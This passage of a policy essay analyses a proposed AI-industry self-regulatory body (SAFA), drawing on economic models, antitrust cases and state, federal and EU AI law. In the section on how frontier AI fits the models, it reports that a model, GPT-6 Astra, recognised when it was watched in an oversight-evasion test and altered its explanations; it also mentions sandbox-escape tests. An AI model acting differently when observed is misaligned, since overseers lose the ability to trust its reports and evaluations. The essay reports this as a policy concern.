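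The outcome depends on whether the government can see what the body actually does. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) considers a body that can announce strict checks and then carry out weaker ones. In the table, once the government has stood down, the brokers gain by switching from high checks to low (17 instead of 11). A government that expects this will check heavily itself, and the body then does best to check nothing. The brokers end up with 8 and the customers with 6, worse for both than the 11 and 13 they could have had. Van Koten found support for this in further experiments. He proposes fairly light supervision, in which the government confirms that the body does what it announced and penalises it if it doesn't.

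SAFA has no such supervisor, and the government's threat to step in is weak because the White House wanted the companies to agree among themselves first. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Some company representatives still hope for a future relationship with the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. But in the model, the body enforces a standard just enough to keep the government away, so it will do very little if the government would barely enforce the standard itself.

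AI is also harder to self-regulate than broking. Badly treated investors can take their money elsewhere, and the fear of losing them gives even a lenient self-regulatory body some reason to investigate. But a hospital attacked with an AI model may never have been a customer of the model's developer, so it has no business to withdraw.

### Reasons to hide a violation

A self-regulatory body that finds a violation must decide whether to disclose it. In *A repeated game of self regulation*, Núñez Errázuriz (2000) considered the case where consumers can't properly observe either fraud or the body's efforts to prevent it, and found five obstacles to the body making any effort at all. One difficulty is that exposing fraud can damage the body, because the public learns that its members cheat and may conclude that the body let them. He also found that public regulation alongside self-regulation can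 strengthen the body's incentive to monitor.

*Can self regulation work?* (Núñez, 2007) models a self-regulatory body that a guilty member can bribe to stay silent. The body then gains from exposing fraud only if doing so improves its reputation enough. The model still produces less fraud than there would be without self-regulation. *Autorregulación con la posibilidad de corrupción* is more pessimistic, with the more likely outcome being cover-ups, impunity and more fraud than if bribery were impossible.

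An AI developer could put pressure on SAFA without bribing anyone. SAFA would have perhaps a dozen members, so it could lose a large part of its income if one left, and its staff would know this even if no member threatened to leave. Requiring departing members to forfeit a deposit, or members to pay fees several years ahead, would weaken that threat.

Laboratory evidence suggests that the public's beliefs matter. Lima and Núñez (2015), in *Does self-regulation work?*, had people play self-regulatory bodies that could disclose fraud or cover it up. The players' behaviour generally matched the theory when everyone knew how likely vigilant and lax bodies were to detect fraud. If people know that vigilant bodies find more violations, they can treat a disclosed violation as a sign of vigilance. SAFA could encourage this by publishing how many tests it ran as well as how many models failed.

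Even sincere checking can weaken the pressure that customers put on developers. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that a body's investigations can crowd out the penalties customers impose by avoiding agents with poor records. A bank that used to question a developer about safety might accept SAFA's approval instead. If SAFA's test was weaker than the bank's questions, the developer would face less pressure than before.

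### How well frontier AI fits the models

Frontier AI favours cooperation in some ways, because there are few developers, they interact repeatedly, and each watches the others' releases closely. But full compliance is much harder to maintain among twelve members than among three. If each member independently has a 95% chance of complying in a given month, the chance that all comply is 86% with three members and 54% with twelve. A twelve-member scheme that collapsed at the first defection wouldn't last long, which is another reason to punish only the offender.

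How quickly rivals notice a defection depends on the rule. Releases are public, so rivals would catch a developer that launched without approval the same day. A developer that dropped a safety test during training might escape notice for a year, which would raise the required discount factor to 0.94 with the original payoffs. The theory also leaves out the possibility that a developer follows every rule and still submits misleading evidence without knowing it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra began to recognise when it was being watched in a test of its ability to evade oversight, and changed its explanations accordingly.

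One developer's failure can damage the whole industry's reputation, but this gives developers a weaker reason to comply than nuclear utilities have from their shared exposure. The government's order against Fable 5, for example, left Anthropic's competitors free to sell. The law could strengthen developers' reason to comply. Thomas describes a proposal under which developers would join private bodies certified by the government in return for protection from liability. If the government decertified a body because of one member's lapse, every member would lose that protection. Members would then have a direct reason to police one another, and perhaps also to hide one another's failures. Thomas objects that the proposal also allows bodies with very few members, where peer pressure would be weak.

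Investors mostly reward speed, which was part of the pressure on Anthropic to change its pledge. Thomas says OpenAI responded to the same pressure by cutting its testing time before release. But some large investors have stakes in several competitors. Google develops its own models and also owns part of Anthropic, so it loses less than a pure rival would if Anthropic wins. In the race model, this means lower enmity and therefore less risk, although competition authorities may dislike such stakes because they weaken rivalry.

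### Developers outside the agreement

Even if members trust each other, the agreement can weaken when customers turn to a developer that never joined, because complying then earns members less. Suppose Meta stays outside SAFA and wins business while members wait for review, reducing the reward for complying, R, from 3 to 2. The required discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.75 if defection is detected after one month, and from 0.84 to 0.93 if it is detected after four.

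Developers outside the scheme aren't far behind. Tom's Hardware reports that in September 2026 Mozilla, which favours open-source software, put open-weight models a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. A 30-day review would use up nearly a quarter of that lead. The loss may be smaller in practice, because a developer can keep training its next model during the review.

The same gap limits how much the members can help everybody else. If they all withheld a dangerous hacking ability, an open-weight model might offer it about four months later. Software companies and hospitals could use those months to fix security flaws, so the delay would be worth having. Withholding the ability for a year would add little unless the open-weight developers agreed to do the same. An average gap may also hide large differences between fields. Open models might be close behind in coding,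 for example, but further behind in biology.

Many of those models are Chinese, and a US body can't fine their developers or hold their deposits. Chinese developers may still work on safety. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has set up an alignment and preparedness team to investigate the risks of more capable systems. An agreement with Chinese developers could start with incident warnings or a common test, which each side could verify without seeing the other's training methods. SAFA could also publish its tests and let foreign developers use them without joining. But these measures wouldn't stop a developer from publishing a model that had failed the tests if it saw a commercial advantage in doing so.

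### Who could refuse a defector

A chokepoint such as cloud hosting can lower T, the payoff from defecting, for members and outsiders alike. If a cloud provider refuses to host an unreviewed model, its developer gains less by skipping review. But cloud providers face the same dilemma as developers. A provider that turns away a popular model loses customers to its competitors, so all the large providers would have to refuse together.

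Cloud companies also have conflicting interests. Google sells cloud services and its own models, Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. Each would profit from a refusal to host a rival's model and lose from a refusal to host its partner's. Meta and xAI run their own data centres, so a refusal would affect them less. Refusals would be most effective against smaller developers that have to rent computing, but those developers are also the most likely to suspect that a refusal has more to do with competition than with safety. Cloud companies could reduce that suspicion by acting only on an outside body's published decision.

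Chips are a slower chokepoint. Nvidia could refuse to sell to a developer that ignored the standard, which would hinder the developer's next generation of models but wouldn't stop it from releasing a finished one. Google would be less affected than most because it designs its own AI chips. Nvidia is unlikely to volunteer, since it has invested in developers and its chief executive objected to the White House plan for a regulator. Governments can compel chip companies, and OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. But such restrictions usually depend on the buyer's country. A Chinese developer that passed every safety test still couldn't buy the chips, so the restrictions give it no reason to take the tests.

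Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Thomas looks at cyber insurance, where insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer. They have done better in recent years, mainly by requiring old precautions such as prompt software updates and two-factor authentication. He concludes that insurance can reduce the worst practices but is poorly suited to finding the best ones at the frontier, where information is secret and soon out of date. An insurer could still easily ask whether a model had passed SAFA's review. But this would influence only developers that needed the insurance, and a developer can sell a model without it, whereas a nuclear plant must be insured to operate.

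Large customers may be the most promising source of pressure on developers to comply. Banks and hospitals are already regulated, they can be harmed by the models they buy, and many have staff who check suppliers. They can also require compliance in their contracts without asking any competitor to do the same. But they would mainly demand protection from failures in their own systems. A bank has little reason to reject a model that works well for it but that strangers could also use to attack a power company. Governments also buy AI, and they do have a reason to consider harm to others, so their purchasing rules could cover misuse by other customers, which private buyers would tend to overlook.

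### Do standards protect the companies that write them?

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, accepts that many people in the industry sincerely worry about safety, but he opposes letting AI companies "form a safety cartel". He says OpenAI and Anthropic have spent huge sums on models and lack strong protection against cheaper competitors. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls to slow down suspicious because Chinese open-weight models are undercutting American ones on price. She thinks the companies are worried about both safety and their business.

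Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, note that professional associations often complain that a group offering similar but poorer services damages their reputation, and ask for that group to be regulated. The complaint can be true and also serve the associations' own interests. Similarly, a serious accident with one careless developer's model could well turn the public against all AI developers.

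Thomas thinks the danger of entrenchment is smaller in AI than in broking. A small brokerage may struggle to pay for compliance, but frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance is "not a meaningful moat". A rough calculation supports this for companies at the frontier. If compliance took twenty engineers, at an assumed $1 million a year each, it would cost $20 million, or 2% of a $1 billion computing budget. For a company that had spent $5 million adapting an open-weight model, the same team would cost four times as much as the model. Thomas's argument therefore holds while the standard covers only models that took enormous amounts of computing to train, but it weakens if the body moves to a capability test, because cheap but capable models would then need review too.

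A rule can also exclude a competitor by requiring something it can't do, however much it spends. Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a model within 24 hours. OpenAI could comply at little cost, but an open-weight developer couldn't comply at all. The rule would have a real safety purpose, since nobody can recall published weights, but it would also remove the cheapest competition. Comparing compliance costs with computing costs doesn't help decide whether such a rule is fair.

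DeMarzo and colleagues' model adds a reason for suspicion. A members' body has an incentive to be lenient with its own members and strict with any outsiders who need its approval, because both benefit the members who fund it. Thomas relies on agency oversight and public comment to catch anticompetitive rules before they take effect, but SAFA's founders plan no government oversight and haven't announced a public comment process.

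SAFA could deal with part of the problem by testing risks instead of business models. It could replace the 24-hour rule with a test of how much harm a model could do once users had removed its safeguards. Many open-weight models would pass because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous, and outsiders could examine why a model failed. The most capable open models might still fail more often than hosted models of equal ability, because a hosted model's safeguards are harder to remove. The open models' developers would then lose business, and SAFA would have to show that the danger justified the loss.

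## Antitrust law and government backing

A developer that lost business because of SAFA's rules could sue SAFA's members. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private plaintiff who wins recovers three times its losses. Courts are especially suspicious of boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. But joint refusals made several private standards effective. Hollywood's distributors refused films without a seal of approval, and wholesalers did the same with comics. An AI body that organized such refusals might lose in court, but without them it might have no serious penalty for a developer that ignored its rules.

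### The dressmakers' tribunals

In the 1930s American law did little to stop one dressmaker from copying another's design, so a group of manufacturers, the Fashion Originators' Guild, refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. Its members made more than 60% of the country's more expensive dresses, and about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers to look for copies, audited its members' books and fined members who supplied a blacklisted shop. It also had trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy.

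The FTC ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). The Guild had wanted to show that copying was wrong and that its system protected designers and the public, but the Court held that this was no defence. Even if every state had outlawed copying, private companies could not combine to punish it with a boycott. The Court called the Guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency". The inspections, fines and appeals that helped the Guild enforce its rules also made it look more like a private government.

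Later courts were more flexible. Judge Bright thought in 1946 that film companies could reasonably refuse to distribute unapproved films. By the 1980s, the Supreme Court mostly reserved automatic condemnation for boycotts by groups that controlled something their competitors needed. In other cases, a court applies the "rule of reason", weighing how an agreement harms competition against how it helps.

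A safety standard would probably get this fuller hearing, but the members couldn't win just by showing that the standard made people safer. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry decide that competition is bad for the public. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may also prevent officials from trading lost competition in AI for greater safety. SAFA's members would do better to argue that customers can't test models themselves, so a common test helps developers compete on safety.

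### How the broadcasters lost their advertising code

The National Association of Broadcasters' television code limited the minutes of advertising per hour and the number of interruptions. It also barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. Viewers may have liked the limits, but restricting the supply of advertising time also tends to raise its price. The Justice Department sued the association in 1979.

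In March 1982 a federal judge, Harold Greene, ruled without a trial that the two-product rule was illegal. The rule forced advertisers with two products to promote to buy more time than they wanted, which hurt small companies most. Greene left the limits on minutes and interruptions for trial, but the association settled that year and gave up the advertising rules. Early in 1983 it closed down the whole code, including standards for programmes that the government had not challenged, because the illegal rule had made the rest too risky to defend.

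Congress later restored part of what the code had done. In 1990 it limited advertising during children's programmes. The same year it gave television companies a three-year antitrust exemption to agree on voluntary guidelines about violence. The exemption covered discussing, writing and publishing guidelines, but not any joint action that led to a boycott. The networks announced common guidelines in 1992. The exemption is a close precedent for a narrow AI waiver because it let competitors write a standard together without letting them punish anyone who ignored it.

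### Tests, delays and punishments

Agreeing on a safety test is the step that would carry the least antitrust risk for SAFA's members. Developers could share methods, report newly found jailbreaks and publish results, while each decided for itself whether to release a model. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this guidance as a useful model for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, provided companies don't also exchange prices, costs or strategic plans.

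Companies can still break antitrust law if they control a test that a competitor's product has to pass. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. The plastic pipe lost by four votes. Its maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable. SAFA would face a similar risk if closed developers voted to fail open-weight models on thin evidence.

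A 2004 law offers some protection to bodies that develop standards through an open and balanced process. If they notify the authorities, courts must judge their standards under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. But the law does not protect the companies that take part in these bodies, and a body run by three competitors might have trouble showing that its process was balanced.

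Agreeing to delay releases is riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. Mondaq notes that each developer may slow down on its own, but that a joint slowdown raises greater concerns. The risk would depend heavily on the terms. An agreement to hold back any model that failed a stated test would restrict a developer only until it fixed the defect in that model. An agreement that everyone wait 90 days would also delay models that had passed every test, and would look much more like a cartel limiting production.

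Punishing outsiders comes closest to the Guild's conduct. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to refuse any model without SAFA's approval, a developer they excluded could call it a boycott by companies that own or fund its competitors. Each cloud company would face less legal risk if it read SAFA's published results and decided independently. But most of them might then accept a popular model without SAFA's approval, for fear of losing customers.

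### Amodei's request for a waiver

Amodei raised the problem on 12 September, in the essay that called for slower AI development. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time deserve suspicion. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

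Ferguson's argument is strong against a broad exemption. Rules that are expensive to follow keep small companies out, and an exemption would let large, established companies cooperate without fear of a lawsuit. The argument is weaker against a waiver limited to conversations about incidents or test methods, which would give the leading developers little power over their competitors. However, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

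OpenAI didn't think it needed an antitrust exemption to talk about safety with its competitors. Altman said on 14 September that the company would not wait for one, and Lehane said the next day that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Two former officials who had been tough on technology companies also opposed special treatment. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". OpenAI is probably right about conversations and shared tests, but that leaves open whether the companies could legally agree on a pace.

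The Justice Department was more welcoming than Ferguson. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of antitrust, said the department was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory that wanted a meeting and said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

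The next day, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed the first lawsuit. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint contains no leaked documents, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance, and they cite his mention of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

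The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Saying publicly that the industry should slow down is not obviously a promise to do so, and nobody had announced a pace or a date. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to object to even sensible commitments if they are any firmer.

Guidance from officials would only partly help. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Customers and competitors can still sue, though a judge may find the letter persuasive. In November, most of the experts who responded to the Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance or prompt review letters instead. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

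SAFA could therefore start now with tests and incident reports, and ask for a review letter before adding penalties. By early December neither agency had published guidance on how far AI developers could cooperate on safety. On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance programmes, but its announcement did not mention antitrust (Department of Justice, 2026).

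### What a government supervisor would add

A law could make membership in the self-regulatory body compulsory, so that a developer couldn't escape a penalty by resigning. It could give an agency power to approve the body's rules and to punish violations if the body didn't. It could also protect members from antitrust suits, either explicitly or because the agency controlled the conduct in question.

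Two cases about the New York Stock Exchange show why supervision matters to protection from antitrust liability. In 1963 the exchange lost to Harold Silver after it cut off his firms without a hearing, and no agency had the power to review the cutoff. In 1975 the exchange won a case brought by investors over its members' fixed commissions, which would ordinarily have been illegal price-fixing. It won because Congress had given the SEC power over commission rates and the SEC had actively used that power.

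The Constitution also limits the power Congress can give a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours binding on their competitors. Four years later it upheld a new coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a government commission decided. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can help the government regulate but can't make binding rules alone. The doctrine doesn't apply to SAFA as long as its only power comes from its members' contracts.

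Courts have applied the principle more recently to horse racing. In 2020 Congress set up a private authority to write national safety and anti-doping rules for the sport under FTC supervision. The FTC could approve or reject the rules but not change them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that this gave the authority too much power, and within weeks Congress let the FTC change the rules. In 2024 the same court ruled against the authority's power to enforce the rules, though other appeals courts disagreed. The Supreme Court set aside the 2024 ruling in 2025 and sent the case back. An AI law that gave its private body the final say on rules or penalties would be open to the same challenge.

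Thomas designed his supervised AI body with this in mind. None of its rules would take effect until a government agency approved them. The agency could also ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline. If the body didn't respond adequately, the agency could write and impose its own rule.

This last power fills a gap in each of two existing systems. The federal energy regulator can order the private electricity body to propose a standard but, in Thomas's account, can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC can change the rules of the bodies it supervises but can't demand a proposal by a deadline. Thomas would combine the two powers because he expects a body left alone to write the minimum set of rules and then stop. If the agency asked for a test of whether models could escape a sandbox, for example, developers would know that officials would write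 the test if the industry delayed, and they would probably prefer to write it themselves.

The agency could also punish developers directly. Thomas thinks the private body would then act first, to keep control of the case. He adds that members would want it to enforce rules that were harder on their competitors than on themselves. If so, they would also have a reason to push it to bring weak cases against competitors.

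### Capture, politics and the need for a law

A supervised body can still serve its members if they choose the people who run it. Thomas would have developers elect the industry's representatives jointly, so that no company had a seat of its own. Each new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent ones. This should keep out anyone obviously loyal to one company. But industry members could also block independent candidates they thought too strict, so the process might favor the candidates developers were most comfortable with.

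The supervisor can be captured too, or use its power for political ends. Thomas accepts that the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He therefore relies on the private board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board itself could remove them. When the supervisor changed a rule, it would have to give reasons and stay within subjects fixed by law, and a court could review the change.

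These protections would have mattered in 2026, when the White House was in a dispute with Anthropic and forced out CAISI's new director over his ties to the company. A supervisor under similar pressure could rewrite a rule so that one developer's model failed. The private board might resist, but the agency could override it, and the scheme needs that override power to be constitutional. More government control therefore makes the scheme easier to defend as lawful but reduces the protection that the board's independence provides.

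Courts might not uphold the board's independence either. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down strict limits on removing members of the board that oversees company auditors, because those limits left the president with too little control. Congress had called that board private, but it had enough public power for the Court to treat its members as government officers. A developer facing a large penalty could make the same argument against an AI board. Thomas's design is closer to FINRA, which has private members and a longer history, but courts are still deciding how much power FINRA can exercise.

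Thomas would build the supervisor out of CAISI, mainly for its expertise, and keep it in the Commerce Department. The SEC knows how to supervise a private body but lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge a model's cyber or biological dangers, and a new agency could take years to set up. The Commerce Department ordered the restrictions on Fable 5, so developers might reasonably want the court review in place before they agreed to this arrangement.

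Congress could instead create an ordinary regulator with industry funding and high salaries. Thomas admits that this would work in theory, but he says Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million or exempt individual agencies from the usual rulemaking procedures, while it has repeatedly given private bodies these freedoms. This is a good reason to expect a private body to hire faster, though it doesn't show that the body would be stricter.

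Thomas's full scheme needs a statute, but he thinks a smaller version could start without one. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protects them from antitrust claims over actions they take under those agreements. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The attorney general must first consult the FTC chairman, Ferguson, and find that a less anticompetitive agreement wouldn't achieve the same purpose. Such an agreement could protect developers who wrote tests together and submitted them to CAISI, but it couldn't require Meta to join.

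### When promises to self-police are real

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied what happens when companies promise to police themselves and a regulator is also watching, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Some plants had committed to self-policing by reporting their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency, which reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and fix problems. Short and Toffel asked which of these plants later improved their compliance.

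Plants were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

The finding about threats may be consistent with the history of Hollywood, where a threat made the studios accept a strict code, because the studios also had an office that checked every film. A company that promises under pressure may do only enough to make the pressure stop, unless somebody keeps checking afterwards. The White House has not set up routine inspections of AI developers like those the plants faced.

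The study has limits as evidence about AI. Plants chose whether to report themselves, and regulators chose which plants to watch, so differences between plants may partly reflect the reasons for those choices. The plants also had to obey detailed pollution laws whether or not they promised anything. An AI developer that breaks a release promise may have broken no law, so an inspector would have less to find.

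### Can the FTC enforce the White House Accord?

The FTC can already act against some broken promises, because federal law bars companies from deceiving consumers. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead people and mattered to their decisions. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

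If a developer announced that an outside auditor had checked its safeguards when none had, the FTC would have a plausible case. Its case would be much weaker if the developer hired an auditor, received a damning report and released the model anyway, because the Accord contains no promise against doing so. A promise that board committees "will aim" to meet is also hard to prove false. The FTC would also need to show that the claim affected customers' choices, which is easier with a bank that asks about safety than with a student who wants help with an essay. If a false claim misled investors in a company that sells shares to the public, securities law would apply.

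The Justice Department's December guidance gives the Accord some indirect weight. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo cites the Accord in describing the controls that companies should have. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. But they would consider this only when they suspected a crime, and the memo "creates no new legal obligations", so a developer that ignored its auditor without breaking the law would face no penalty under it.

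### State and European law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. No official has to approve a model before release.

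New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have set a legal standard that a model could fail, but the governor negotiated changes that removed it and reduced the fines. The final law relies on disclosure instead and is closer to California's.

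Illinois will require developers to have annual independent audits of their compliance from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. This is stronger than the Accord because a developer can't decline a legally required audit. But an auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework can't do much about a weak framework.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, was introduced in 2025 but did not pass that year. In its original form, it would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. This defence gave companies a reason to join that SAFA can't match, but a generous defence could have left an injured person with no compensation because a lenient certifier had approved the model.

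The European Union has much larger penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. Developers don't need its approval before release, but those that want European customers have to take the risk of withdrawal seriously.

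In the earlier example, it took a penalty of about $0.58 billion to deter a developer with $70 billion in revenue from taking a 30-day head start. New York's $3 million is about half of 1% of that. The European maximum would be $2.1 billion, easily enough if the chance of a penalty were one-half but too little if it were one in ten. However, the Commission calculates the maximum from the previous year's revenue, which can be much lower for a company growing this fast. If the developer's revenue had been $20 billion the year before, the maximum would be $0.6 billion, only just enough if the chance of a penalty were one-half.

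### Federal bills after the November elections

In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described a private draft that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a serious, foreseeable and imminent risk. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.

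The draft would give a developer a judge and a written standard, both of which Anthropic lacked in the Fable 5 dispute. No other federal agency could suspend a model. But the government would have to meet a high threshold, perhaps with only days before a launch. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, incidents and outside evaluation, so a developer might face fewer rules in total than it does now.

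On 30 November Amodei outlined broader proposals, including safety tests with government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

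Members of Congress had several other proposals, none of which was law by early December. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three other representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of their own AI safety bill on 19 November.

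Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get those votes because several Republican senators also want rules. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Trump opposes binding AI regulation, so a bill strong enough to create Thomas's supervisor would probably need his agreement or many Republican votes against him. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports, to have a better chance. Those would help an industry body detect violations, but they would not require any developer to join it.
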